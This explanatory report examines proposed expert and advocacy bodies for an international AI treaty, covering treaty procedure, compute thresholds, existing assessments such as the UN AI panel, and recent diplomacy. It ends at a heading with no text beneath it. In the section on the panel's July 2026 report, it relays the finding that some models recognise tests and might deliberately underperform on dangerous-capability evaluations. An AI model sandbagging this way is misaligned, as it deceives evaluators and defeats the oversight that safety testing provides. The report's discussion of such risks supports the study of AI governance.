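# Expert and Advocacy Bodies for an International AI Treaty

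## What are the two bodies, and why might an AI treaty need them?

An international treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would bind states to limits on how companies and governments build or use the most capable AI systems. As of December 2026, no binding global treaty exists, though many have been proposed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and finds several reasons for acting internationally: the supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking compliance takes cooperation; harm from AI crosses borders; and competing states may neglect safety.

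Most of these proposals would restrict AI models whose training takes more than a set amount of computation. Somebody would have to advise governments on whether that threshold still identifies the dangerous models, and press them to join the treaty and comply with it. One design gives these jobs to two separate bodies. An expert body assesses evidence for the member states and takes no side on what they should decide. People sometimes imagine it as a "World AI Organization", though no body of exactly that name exists. An advocacy body's declared aim is to get states to join the treaty, put it into national law and comply with it.

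### How a treaty regime works

A treaty regime is a treaty together with the bodies, meetings and procedures that keep it working. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps the official papers of several nuclear treaties, explains how states join a treaty. After negotiators agree on a text, states sign it. Signing allows a state to proceed to ratification and obliges it, in good faith, to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but does not usually bind it to the treaty's rules. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty. Between signing and ratifying, a government seeks whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and passes the laws that give the treaty effect at home. A state that did not sign can join later by accession if the treaty allows it.

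A treaty may not take effect even after some states have ratified it. Its text sets how many states must consent, and *Introduction to Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2025) explains that it creates no binding rights or duties until that many have. The treaty then enters into force, and the states that accepted it are its parties.

The first binding treaty on AI is still not in force, years after work on it began. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, started work on its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2019 and opened it for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into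 force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, according to eucrim's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The European Union is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

Once a treaty is in force, its parties meet regularly in a conference of the parties, which makes decisions under the treaty. According to the Institut de Droit International's study *Statut et fonctions des assemblées des Etats parties à un traité* (2023), these conferences can typically set up subsidiary bodies, adopt rules of procedure, instruct the treaty's staff, known as the secretariat, and develop the treaty through new commitments, binding or not. According to ecbi (2025), a training programme for climate negotiators, the UN climate convention's secretariat arranges meetings, compiles and transmits reports, and gives the parties technical help.

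The climate convention has also long separated scientific advice from implementation, with a permanent subsidiary body for each. Wilson (2021), in *What are the UNFCCC Subsidiary Bodies?*, notes that both report to the conference and typically meet at the same time, twice a year. Government delegates sit on both, so neither is an independent expert body, and neither exists to campaign.

Treaties often put technical detail in an annex, which the parties can in many cases change more easily than the main text. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, lists the chemicals subject to its inspections in an annex, and its parties can change that list without each ratifying the treaty again. Other treaties, called framework conventions, state general aims and leave specific duties to later agreements called protocols. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, for example, added such duties to the 1985 Vienna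 Convention on the ozone layer. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas favour a broad framework for AI that includes firm obligations from the start on matters where states agree. They warn that many framework conventions without such obligations have achieved little.

### An invented treaty

A hypothetical treaty, called the Example Treaty here, helps to show who would do what. Under it, no state party may allow a training run of more than 10^26 operations on its territory until reviewers have examined the plan. A training run is the process by which developers fit a model to data, and an operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A limit of this kind is called a compute threshold. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need roughly 3,200 years to reach this threshold, while a hundred thousand such chips working together at full speed would need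 about twelve days. The rule would therefore apply to a small number of organisations with very large data centres.

The Example Treaty puts the duty to review in its main text and the number 10^26 in an annex. Scholefield and colleagues recount that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and that a vetoed Californian bill would have started with the same threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. Proposals for international treaties tend to set lower thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25.

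### What each body would do

Four kinds of body could have a part in such a treaty, and each would answer a different question.

| Body | Question | Task under the Example Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Expert body | What is true? | Report whether models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations have gained dangerous abilities |
| Advocacy body | Are states carrying out the treaty? | Press states to ratify, and to pass laws that make companies submit their plans |
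| Verification body | Did this party break the rule? | Inspect data centres and records for runs that nobody reviewed |
| Regulator | May this run go ahead? | Examine a planned run and allow or refuse it |

Advocacy and verification are different jobs, though they are easily confused because both concern compliance. Suppose a party to the Example Treaty has ratified it but never passed a law obliging its companies to submit their plans. Anyone who reads the country's laws can see the gap, and advocacy staff can point it out, offer a model law and embarrass the government in front of its peers. But finding out whether a company there has secretly trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations takes inspectors with a legal right to enter buildings and read logs. An accusation from inspectors also carries consequences that a campaigner's complaint does not.

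The expert body would be limited in a different way, because it could not act on its own findings. Its scientists might report that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can now do the things that worried negotiators about models trained with more than 10^26. The conference of the parties would then decide whether to lower the threshold in the annex, and the regulator would decide whether to stop a project.

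Many proposals give several of these functions to one body. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, calls for an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large training runs and restrict research. (Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability.) Scholefield and colleagues discuss scientific consensus, auditing and verification as separate processes, but their proposed treaty would let a network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI models) pause development. Both proposals describe regulators, whose staff would need expert knowledge. But the power to halt a project would also give developers and governments a strong reason to fight over the regulators' findings.

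### Two meanings of "advocacy body"

An advocacy body can be either an official organ of the treaty or an independent coalition of campaign groups. The parties to the treaty create and fund the official organ and instruct it to promote implementation, as with the small Implementation Support Unit that serves the 1997 landmine ban. An independent coalition doesn't need anyone's permission to exist and can criticise any government.

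The Framework Convention Alliance is a well-known coalition from tobacco control. *WHO FCTC How we got here and where we are going* recounts that while governments negotiated the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the alliance's member groups argued out their differences in private, agreed on the measures they wanted and then presented a united position. AI has newer coalitions of this kind. Guerreschi, who heads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, describes an alliance of ten non-governmental organisations campaigning for a treaty led by the United States and China. (The Baruch Plan was an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.) The alliance aims to persuade about a dozen people who might sway President Trump.

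The two forms differ in timing as much as in independence. A coalition can work for a treaty before anyone has drafted it, while an official organ is created only with the treaty or after it, too late to help bring it about. However, an official organ can do things that outsiders find hard, such as working with a ministry for months while officials write the national law.

### The problem the pair is meant to solve

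AI changes faster than treaties do. The Council of Europe began work on its AI convention in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and the convention is still not in force. A compute threshold goes out of date especially fast because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If, for illustration, that requirement halved every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and a company could then train it under the Example Treaty without any review. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, one has the parties meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while two specialists in compute thresholds suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Few diplomatic conferences could revise it that often without help.

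A treaty can avoid this problem by leaving numbers out. The Council of Europe describes its convention as essentially technology-neutral, so that it can stand the test of time. Such a text contains no technical limits that experts could find outdated, but it also gives inspectors none to check. A treaty that does set numerical limits needs somebody to review whether they are still suitable.

An expert body has to get facts from companies, which hold much of the technical knowledge. Leading developers run their own tests for dangerous abilities and choose what to publish in the documents that accompany a model. Outside testers face limits too. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI safety institute as saying that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI. While the panel was being designed, the Oxford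 Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended allowing up to three people with industry ties in each working group. A panel might know too little without such people, but it would have trouble convincing anyone that it was impartial if it were full of them.

Governments also have reasons to distrust each other's experts. If an American agency announced that models of a certain size were dangerous, officials in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether it wanted to slow Chinese laboratories, and Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese warning. The divide between the two countries is growing, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Smaller countries have a different complaint, which is that they are left out. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a UN advisory body,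 counts hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles on AI and finds that none is truly global and that whole parts of the world are missing from the discussion. A joint expert body would give all these governments a single account of the facts, written with help from their own nationals. They might still not believe it, and nobody has yet tested this on a treaty that requires a major power to give something up.

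Twenty of the 21 signatories of the Council of Europe convention have yet to ratify it, and better information would not have changed that. Parliaments have other business and tend to put ratification off unless someone keeps asking for it. This is the argument for having the second body, even where experts agree completely.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of pairing an expert body with an advocacy body has no known author, and its two parts come from separate proposals. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended an expert body, led by independent scientists, that would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. It wanted this work kept separate from a broader UN assessment, which it expected to be slower and less technical. The idea of an advocacy body comes from campaigns such as the tobacco alliance, and groups such as Guerreschi's apply it to AI.

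The closest thing to a combined plan comes from IAIGA, a non-profit in Geneva. Its *Introducing International AI Governance Alliance* announces two goals, an independent global organisation and a binding treaty on AI safety. But the organisation would coordinate AI research and distribute the economic benefits of AI, which goes far beyond assessing evidence, and the alliance itself would pursue the treaty. An article on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog instead argues for a single intergovernmental organisation that includes experts and civil society. These are two of many proposals for new bodies. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 such proposals into seven models.

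### Where treaty-making stands in December 2026

The Council of Europe convention would not limit advanced AI even if it were in force. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it excludes national defence and exempts research and development unless testing could interfere with those values. In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) notes that the agreement provides for only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat.

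Talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject than AI, ended in Geneva on 21 November with an agreement to continue for two more years, according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. The talks required consensus, so Russia's refusal was enough to keep the word out. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a weapons treaty, condemned the delay but could not prevent it. An expert report probably could not have prevented it either, since Russia did not want to negotiate.

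The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have made smaller arrangements with each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. In November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither arrangement binds any third country. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at the same November talks, in Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

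## What work would a global expert body on AI do?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks worldwide, speaking at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026. He said countries needed a shared understanding of emerging risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A global expert body could help with all of this, but some tasks require far more authority than others. Almost any institution can collect published figures on AI, but testing a company's unreleased model requires the company's consent or a law that compels it, and the result may decide whether the model ever goes on sale. The main tasks, ordered from least to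 most authority required, are gathering data, assessing science, warning of incidents, setting technical standards and evaluating models.

### Gathering data

Governments lack basic facts about AI, such as how much companies invest and which systems affect the most people. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) proposes a body to collect them. Its staff would keep a register of the most important AI systems, judged by how many people each affects, how many hours they spend with it and how much is at stake. They would also bring together figures on spending, location and use that many organisations now hold separately. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests a clearing house, or central store of information, for the latest advances in civilian AI research. The Cartagena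 Protocol, a treaty on biosafety, already has one for information about genetically modified organisms.

This work needs analysts and database engineers more than eminent scientists. It also needs data that companies keep to themselves, including test results and figures on how customers use their models. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a trusted intermediary could collect such data, remove or combine the sensitive details and pass on the rest. This would require companies to trust the intermediary with their secrets and governments to trust that companies had not sent only favourable data.

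Under the Example Treaty, the body might give the parties a yearly count of training runs above 10^25 and 10^26 operations, with an estimate of how fast the threshold is going out of date. That estimate is hard to make because training costs fall for two reasons, cheaper chips and better algorithms. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance fell about tenfold every two years, a fall that would combine both effects. Only better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed, which can let a developer stay below the threshold, so the parties would need separate figures for the two.

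### Assessing the science

To judge how worried to be about AI, a government needs a scientific assessment as well as a count of training runs. A scientific assessment is a structured review of existing research that experts write to inform governments. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote one recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Ho's group proposed a similar Commission on Frontier AI, which would convene experts to review the opportunities and risks of the most capable systems. Like the IPCC, it would aim to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive".

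An assessment requires a small permanent staff, outside reviewers and many researchers, usually on loan from universities. It also requires research to review, though not strictly access to the models. In 2023 there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, so Ho and colleagues wanted the commission to hold conferences, publish research agendas and write a common framework of concepts. Maas and Villalobos, in their review for the Institute for Law & AI, report a related objection from a scholar named Roberts: the IPCC followed almost two decades of international climate assessments, and AI had no such history. This objection is weaker now that the UN AI panel and the International AI Safety Report exist. Another objection in the review still applies: climate scientists have rich public data, while researchers studying digital technology often cannot get the data they need.

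Speed is a further difficulty. An IPCC cycle typically takes five to seven years, and the parties to the Example Treaty could not wait that long to learn that models below the threshold had become dangerous. An early plan for an AI panel, by Kemp and others, combined a full assessment every three years with quick reports on urgent subjects. The Carnegie Endowment suggests dividing the work among several panels, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol do with the science, technology and environmental effects of ozone depletion.

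### Warning of incidents

Even a yearly assessment would be too slow to deal with an AI system that had just helped someone make a pathogen. Mulgan and colleagues gave this kind of risk as an example of what a global incident database should cover. Each entry would record what the system was for, how its developers had trained and tested it, and what happened. The observatory could also take reports from whistleblowers, because companies have little reason to disclose their own near misses.

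An alert system would complement a database of past incidents by warning people when a new one requires action. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) sketches such a system, supported by the UN AI panel. (Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project behind the paper.) Experts would sort risks by severity, with routine ones going to technical meetings and the gravest to national leaders. Both the alerts and the severity ratings have precedents in nuclear safety, where one convention requires states to give immediate notice of accidents that may spread radiation abroad, and an international scale grades how serious such events are.

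To issue alerts, the body would need staff on duty at all hours, secure channels to governments and companies, and someone with a legal duty to report. Each alert would be a short, graded notice to the parties. Issuing alerts would give the staff more power than writing long reports, because they would have to decide whether to sound the alarm before the evidence was complete, and a notice that named a product could greatly harm its maker. After too many false alarms, governments would ignore the body. The parties could reduce the staff's discretion by agreeing beforehand on the grades and what triggers each one.

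### Setting technical standards

The Example Treaty would need standards for measuring training compute from the start. Without them, the same project could fall below 10^26 operations in one country, where the developer counts only the final training run, and above it in another, where failed attempts and later rounds of training are included. Engineers can settle on a counting method, although companies close to the threshold will lobby over it. Other standards would set limits, such as how much help with bioweapons a model may give before it is too dangerous to release. Deciding that is a political matter, even if the answer appears in a technical document.

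The second body that Ho and colleagues proposed, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its closest precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which has 193 member states. According to the Carnegie Endowment, representatives and industry experts prepare the aviation body's standards, and it audits how governments apply them but does not audit airlines. It publishes the results of safety audits but shares the results of security audits only with its members. If an airline breaks the rules, all members are expected to close their airspace to it. Ho and colleagues think states could likewise refuse to import AI from countries that the AI organisation has not certified.

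This work takes engineers, lawyers, committees that include industry, and a voting procedure, and it produces a draft that becomes binding only if the parties adopt it. Ho and colleagues warn that the process tends to be slow and might need faster expert bodies alongside it. More fundamentally, the Carnegie Endowment doubts that any single body could write good rules for hospitals, aircraft and nuclear plants, because AI, like electricity, has uses everywhere, whereas aviation is one industry. The World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency have started work on AI in their own fields. That leaves a global AI body the narrower job of setting out how to measure and test the most capable general-purpose models.

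### Evaluating models

An evaluation tests a particular model, for instance to see whether it can guide a novice through making a weapon or break into a computer network by itself. Evaluators need nearly as much technical skill as the developers, a lot of computing power, premises secure enough to hold valuable models, and deeper access than ordinary customers get. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that even a body that only assesses science would have to negotiate standing arrangements with companies for access to their latest models. Companies have reasons to resist, including the fear that someone will copy their work.

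Developers in the United States may also be under little legal pressure to agree. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement mainly about self-regulation. Unless a treaty required companies to give access, an international evaluator would probably see only the models they chose to show it.

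The evaluators would give the parties findings about specific companies' models, and the evaluators' power would depend on the consequences of those findings. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a Scientific Advisory Board that would write safety tests, which every project might have to pass before large-scale deployment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of intellectual tasks.) The board would also approve or reject research proposals. The same experts would establish the facts, write the rule and apply it, and some would come from leading developers such as OpenAI.

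An expert body can help with evaluation without having access to the models itself. The World Internet Conference proposes shared testing platforms and sets of test questions for national regulators to use. This avoids disputes over access, but governments would have to trust one another's results, and an international expert body was meant to provide that trust.

### What the proposals would create, and what exists

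The idea of a global expert body predates ChatGPT. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI, similar to the IPCC. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, rejected it in 2019 after an American veto, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020). A smaller version of the plan became the Global Partnership on AI, which began work in 2020. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment judged that the partnership had gained no authoritative role.

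Larger plans followed in 2023. Maas and Villalobos found seven models in the literature: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building, coordination of regulation, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and the sharing of benefits. Only the first is purely expert work. Ho and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four institutions that covered a similar range. Besides the commission and the standards organisation, these were a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would be a public-private partnership to give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and an AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers models and computing power to work on safety. They doubted that their commission could build scientific consensus, especially if it sought broad political representation, and thought that less formal advisory panels might cope better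 with the pace of change.

Mulgan and colleagues proposed an observatory that would mostly provide facts and analysis, but would also offer governments model laws and policy options. Christoph's proposed organisation would go much further, enforcing a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised AGI development by tracking computing power, inspecting facilities and imposing penalties. States with advanced AI would start with 100 votes each in its assembly and the least advanced with 25. Companies and civil society groups would share 200 votes, so some of the firms under inspection would have a say in the inspectors' budget.

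Under the World Internet Conference's plan of November 2025, the UN General Assembly would give a mandate to a new platform that coordinates the UN's scattered work on AI, sets standards and has some power to oversee what states do. Conventions could gradually turn its standards into legal duties. In an emergency, governments would act together to suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of models or freeze payments.

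Governments have mostly built the weaker parts of these plans. Experts write international assessments, and several countries have institutes that test models, but no global body can approve a training run or inspect a data centre. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) recalls that there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious when the UN discussed the matter at a 2024 summit. Chesterman was well placed to know this but not a detached observer, having been principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI while it drafted its report that year.

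### One assessment or two

Most of the institution-building so far has gone into assessment. Pouget and colleagues, whose paper came out of an expert workshop in July 2024, concluded that no single assessment could satisfy everyone who needs one. Governments are more likely to accept a report that they helped to write, but their involvement slows it down and can soften its conclusions. More countries are interested in a report that covers jobs, development and human rights, but such a report has less room for technical depth. Peer-reviewed papers are the most reliable sources, but the newest evidence is often unpublished and held by companies.

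This reasoning led to the Carnegie recommendation to keep a yearly assessment of advanced AI separate from the UN's broader one. The UN's assessment would cover benefits as well as risks, involve governments closely and take several years. In the IPCC, government representatives approve the summary line by line, and Pouget and colleagues saw value in that laborious process because it commits governments to the findings. In the yearly report, independent academics would have the final say over the text, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions.

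Pouget and colleagues found no ideal host for the faster report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy states, had the best record of producing annual technical reports, but China was unlikely to take part as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was less politically contentious, but its funding was unreliable. A network of national AI safety institutes would bring expertise, though few countries had one. Pouget and colleagues advised against giving both reports to the UN, partly because this might compromise the faster report's independence. If only one assessment were possible, however, they wanted the UN to lead it.

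Two reports might disagree, leaving each government to quote the one that suits it. Pouget and colleagues wanted the two teams to share advisers and attend each other's meetings, but not to wait for each other or harmonise their findings. Two assessments now exist, the UN AI panel's and the International AI Safety Report, but they don't divide the work as Pouget and colleagues proposed. The UN chose a panel of experts over a negotiation among governments, so scientists write both reports, and neither has the line-by-line government approval that was supposed to be the UN's special contribution.

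### One organisation or several

The choice between one assessment and two is part of a wider dispute about whether AI needs a central organisation. Cihon and colleagues studied this question through the history of trade, environmental and other treaties. The best argument for centralisation is that it makes it easier for poor countries to take part. Every additional body holds meetings, asks for reports and hires from the same small pool of AI specialists, and a poor country can't send a delegation to each as a rich one can. Separate bodies can also work against each other. For years the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and the parties were slow to correct this because climate was covered by a different treaty.

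Cihon and colleagues warn that relying on one central institution is risky. If companies or a powerful state capture it, or if its founders design it badly, no rival body could take over, and its failure may discredit better plans. It would also be slow to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a cut of 38%. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a poor central body could be worse than none, and that the details of its design matter more than the principle of centralising.

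Later writers mostly favour several bodies. The Carnegie Endowment argues that this would let governments choose different members for different tasks and start work without a treaty, but concedes that rivals such as the United States and China could each retreat to the forum they prefer. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, would leave AI to existing UN agencies, each in its own field, because states disagree far more about long-term AI risks than about the spread of nuclear weapons. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries and water supplies that many overlapping groups managed without a single authority.

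But unlike fishing communities, which can see when their neighbours overfish, AI developers cannot see into each other's data centres. The existing bodies have not divided up their work very well either. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite a study by Geith and others that mapped more than a hundred institutions working on AI and found only a weak division of labour among them. The study predates the newest bodies, but there is little sign that they have improved the situation. Chesterman doubts that structure is the main problem. A handful of companies decide what to build and when to release it, and states control markets and strategic supplies, so any arrangement depends on whether those companies and states want it to work.

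Most of this dispute is about bodies that make rules, and an expert body makes none. Whether one expert body is better than several probably depends on the task. One incident database in a common format is more useful than five that nobody can combine, and the same is true of a register of AI systems. Assessments and evaluations benefit from a second team, which can catch the first team's mistakes and continue the work if a government captures the first.

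### Which tasks an impartial body can do

Every task on the list includes one question that experts can answer without taking sides and another that involves weighing safety against other goals. The Example Treaty shows the difference between the two.

| Task | Question for the experts | Question for the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | How many training runs passed 10^26 operations last year? | Which figures must companies disclose? |
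| Assessing science | Have smaller models gained dangerous abilities? | How much danger is acceptable? |
| Warning of incidents | Where does this incident fall on the agreed scale? | Should anyone suspend the system? |
| Setting technical standards | How should developers count operations? | Where should the threshold lie? |
| Evaluating models | What did this model do in the agreed tests? | May the developer release it? |

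Gathering data and assessing science are the easiest tasks to keep impartial, though someone still has to choose the subject. Pouget and colleagues observe that a report limited to the risks of advanced AI may frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. If the parties set the questions and the experts write the answers, that choice is made openly. Warnings can also be impartial if the parties have fixed the scale in advance, as can evaluations if someone other than the experts decides what happens to a model that does badly.

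An expert body is most likely to make policy without anyone noticing when it sets standards, because a number can look technical when it is really a policy choice. Christoph defines AGI partly by training runs of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, which is about 8.6 × 10^22 operations and less than a thousandth of the Example Treaty's threshold. Whoever chooses between the two figures decides how many developers need permission to work. Model laws raise a milder form of the same problem, because an observatory that drafts them has to favor some policies over others, even if governments can ignore its drafts.

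An expert body could not stay impartial if it approved research, as Christoph's scientific board would, or ordered a halt to deployment in an emergency. Both decisions require judging whether the benefits of going ahead are worth the risk, and scientists who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about that.

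## What do the expert assessments of AI that already exist show?

Two groups of experts already assess AI for governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel) published its first report in July 2026. The International AI Safety Report, started by a smaller group of governments, reached its second edition in February 2026.

### The UN panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by a resolution adopted without a vote. In its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Assembly told the panel to review research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add briefs on particular subjects. The resolution gives it no right to demand data from companies.

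The mandate also excludes AI for military purposes. Under the Example Treaty this would leave a serious gap, because an army, like a company, can carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and the panel could not advise the parties about it. The panel has read the exclusion broadly, and its July report leaves out malicious uses of chemical and biological technology where they concern the military.

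The panel has no guaranteed budget. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support it from existing resources and invites voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, which the UN must make public. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology, in the session that opens in September 2027. If the panel has displeased enough governments by then, it could lose its mandate before its members finish their terms.

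### How 40 people got onto the panel

The resolution directed Secretary-General Guterres to hold an open call and recommend 40 people, balanced by region and gender, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality. Governments could nominate people, but Guterres only had to give their nominations "due consideration". More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated, according to an Associated Press story in the Inquirer, and three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies.

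The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists academics, company researchers, officials and people from civil society. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

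The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026 for three-year terms. This time the United States demanded a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

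The other 72 UN members cast no vote, possibly only because their delegates were absent. The American vote is harder to discount, since the United States has most of the world's computing power for AI and a treaty limiting advanced AI would achieve little without American participation. The panel includes two Americans and two Chinese, but they serve as individuals and cannot commit their governments.

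### What the panel reported in July 2026

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in early March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The Panel (2026) describes the report as a broad consensus and does not expect every member to endorse every point.

The panel's main conclusion is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% by the spring of 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. When scores approach 100%, a test can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. High scores may also reflect answers memorised during training. Some models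 can recognise that they are being tested, and might deliberately perform badly in a test for dangerous abilities so that the testers wrongly judge them safe.

The panel also noted how much control developers have over the safety testing of their own models. Medicines and aircraft must pass independent tests, and the panel concluded that without something similar for AI, assurance of safety depends mainly on the developers' goodwill. There are few such developers, and private firms built 91% of the notable models of 2025. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters that year, and China had 15%.

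A case study on cybersecurity describes how an AI model in early 2026 found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they began using advanced models to look for them. Attackers could use the same models to find and exploit flaws, so the companies that developed them gave access only to a chosen group of organisations. The panel observed that companies were making decisions that had become matters of international policy.

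Where studies conflicted, the panel generally reported both results. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel's explanation was that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. It made a similar point about schools, citing a trial of nearly a thousand pupils in Türkiye. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than pupils without one, but did worse on a later test. A tutoring program that gave hints raised practice results by 127% and reduced the harm to later test results.

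Little of this would surprise a specialist, and the mandate does not require new research. The report is a weak guide for a treaty with numerical limits. It explains why test results are hard to trust, but its executive summary does not mention compute thresholds or estimate how much training a dangerous model needs. The parties to the Example Treaty could not use it to decide whether to keep the limit at 10^26. They would have to ask the panel a narrower question, and the panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states.

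Writing the report in about three months led to small errors. The panel describes the rise in Firefox bug fixes as a 1,000% surge, although its own figures imply an increase of at least 1,300%. The executive summary puts the share of jobs in 2018 that were new since 1945 at over 60%, but the body of the report gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, and counts from 1940. Neither error affects a conclusion, but a government that disliked the conclusions could use such errors to discredit them.

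The panel also struggled to avoid giving advice. It wrote that AI needs "proactive investment" to reflect more of the world's languages and cultures, and that rapid international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom. It added that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, might help countries pool their resources. An article at Tech Policy Press treated the fund as the panel's own proposal and criticised it as an inadequate answer to the concentration of AI in a few companies. A government that opposes international AI standards could fairly say that the panel had taken a side, even though the panel did not tell governments to pass any particular law in these passages.

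### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

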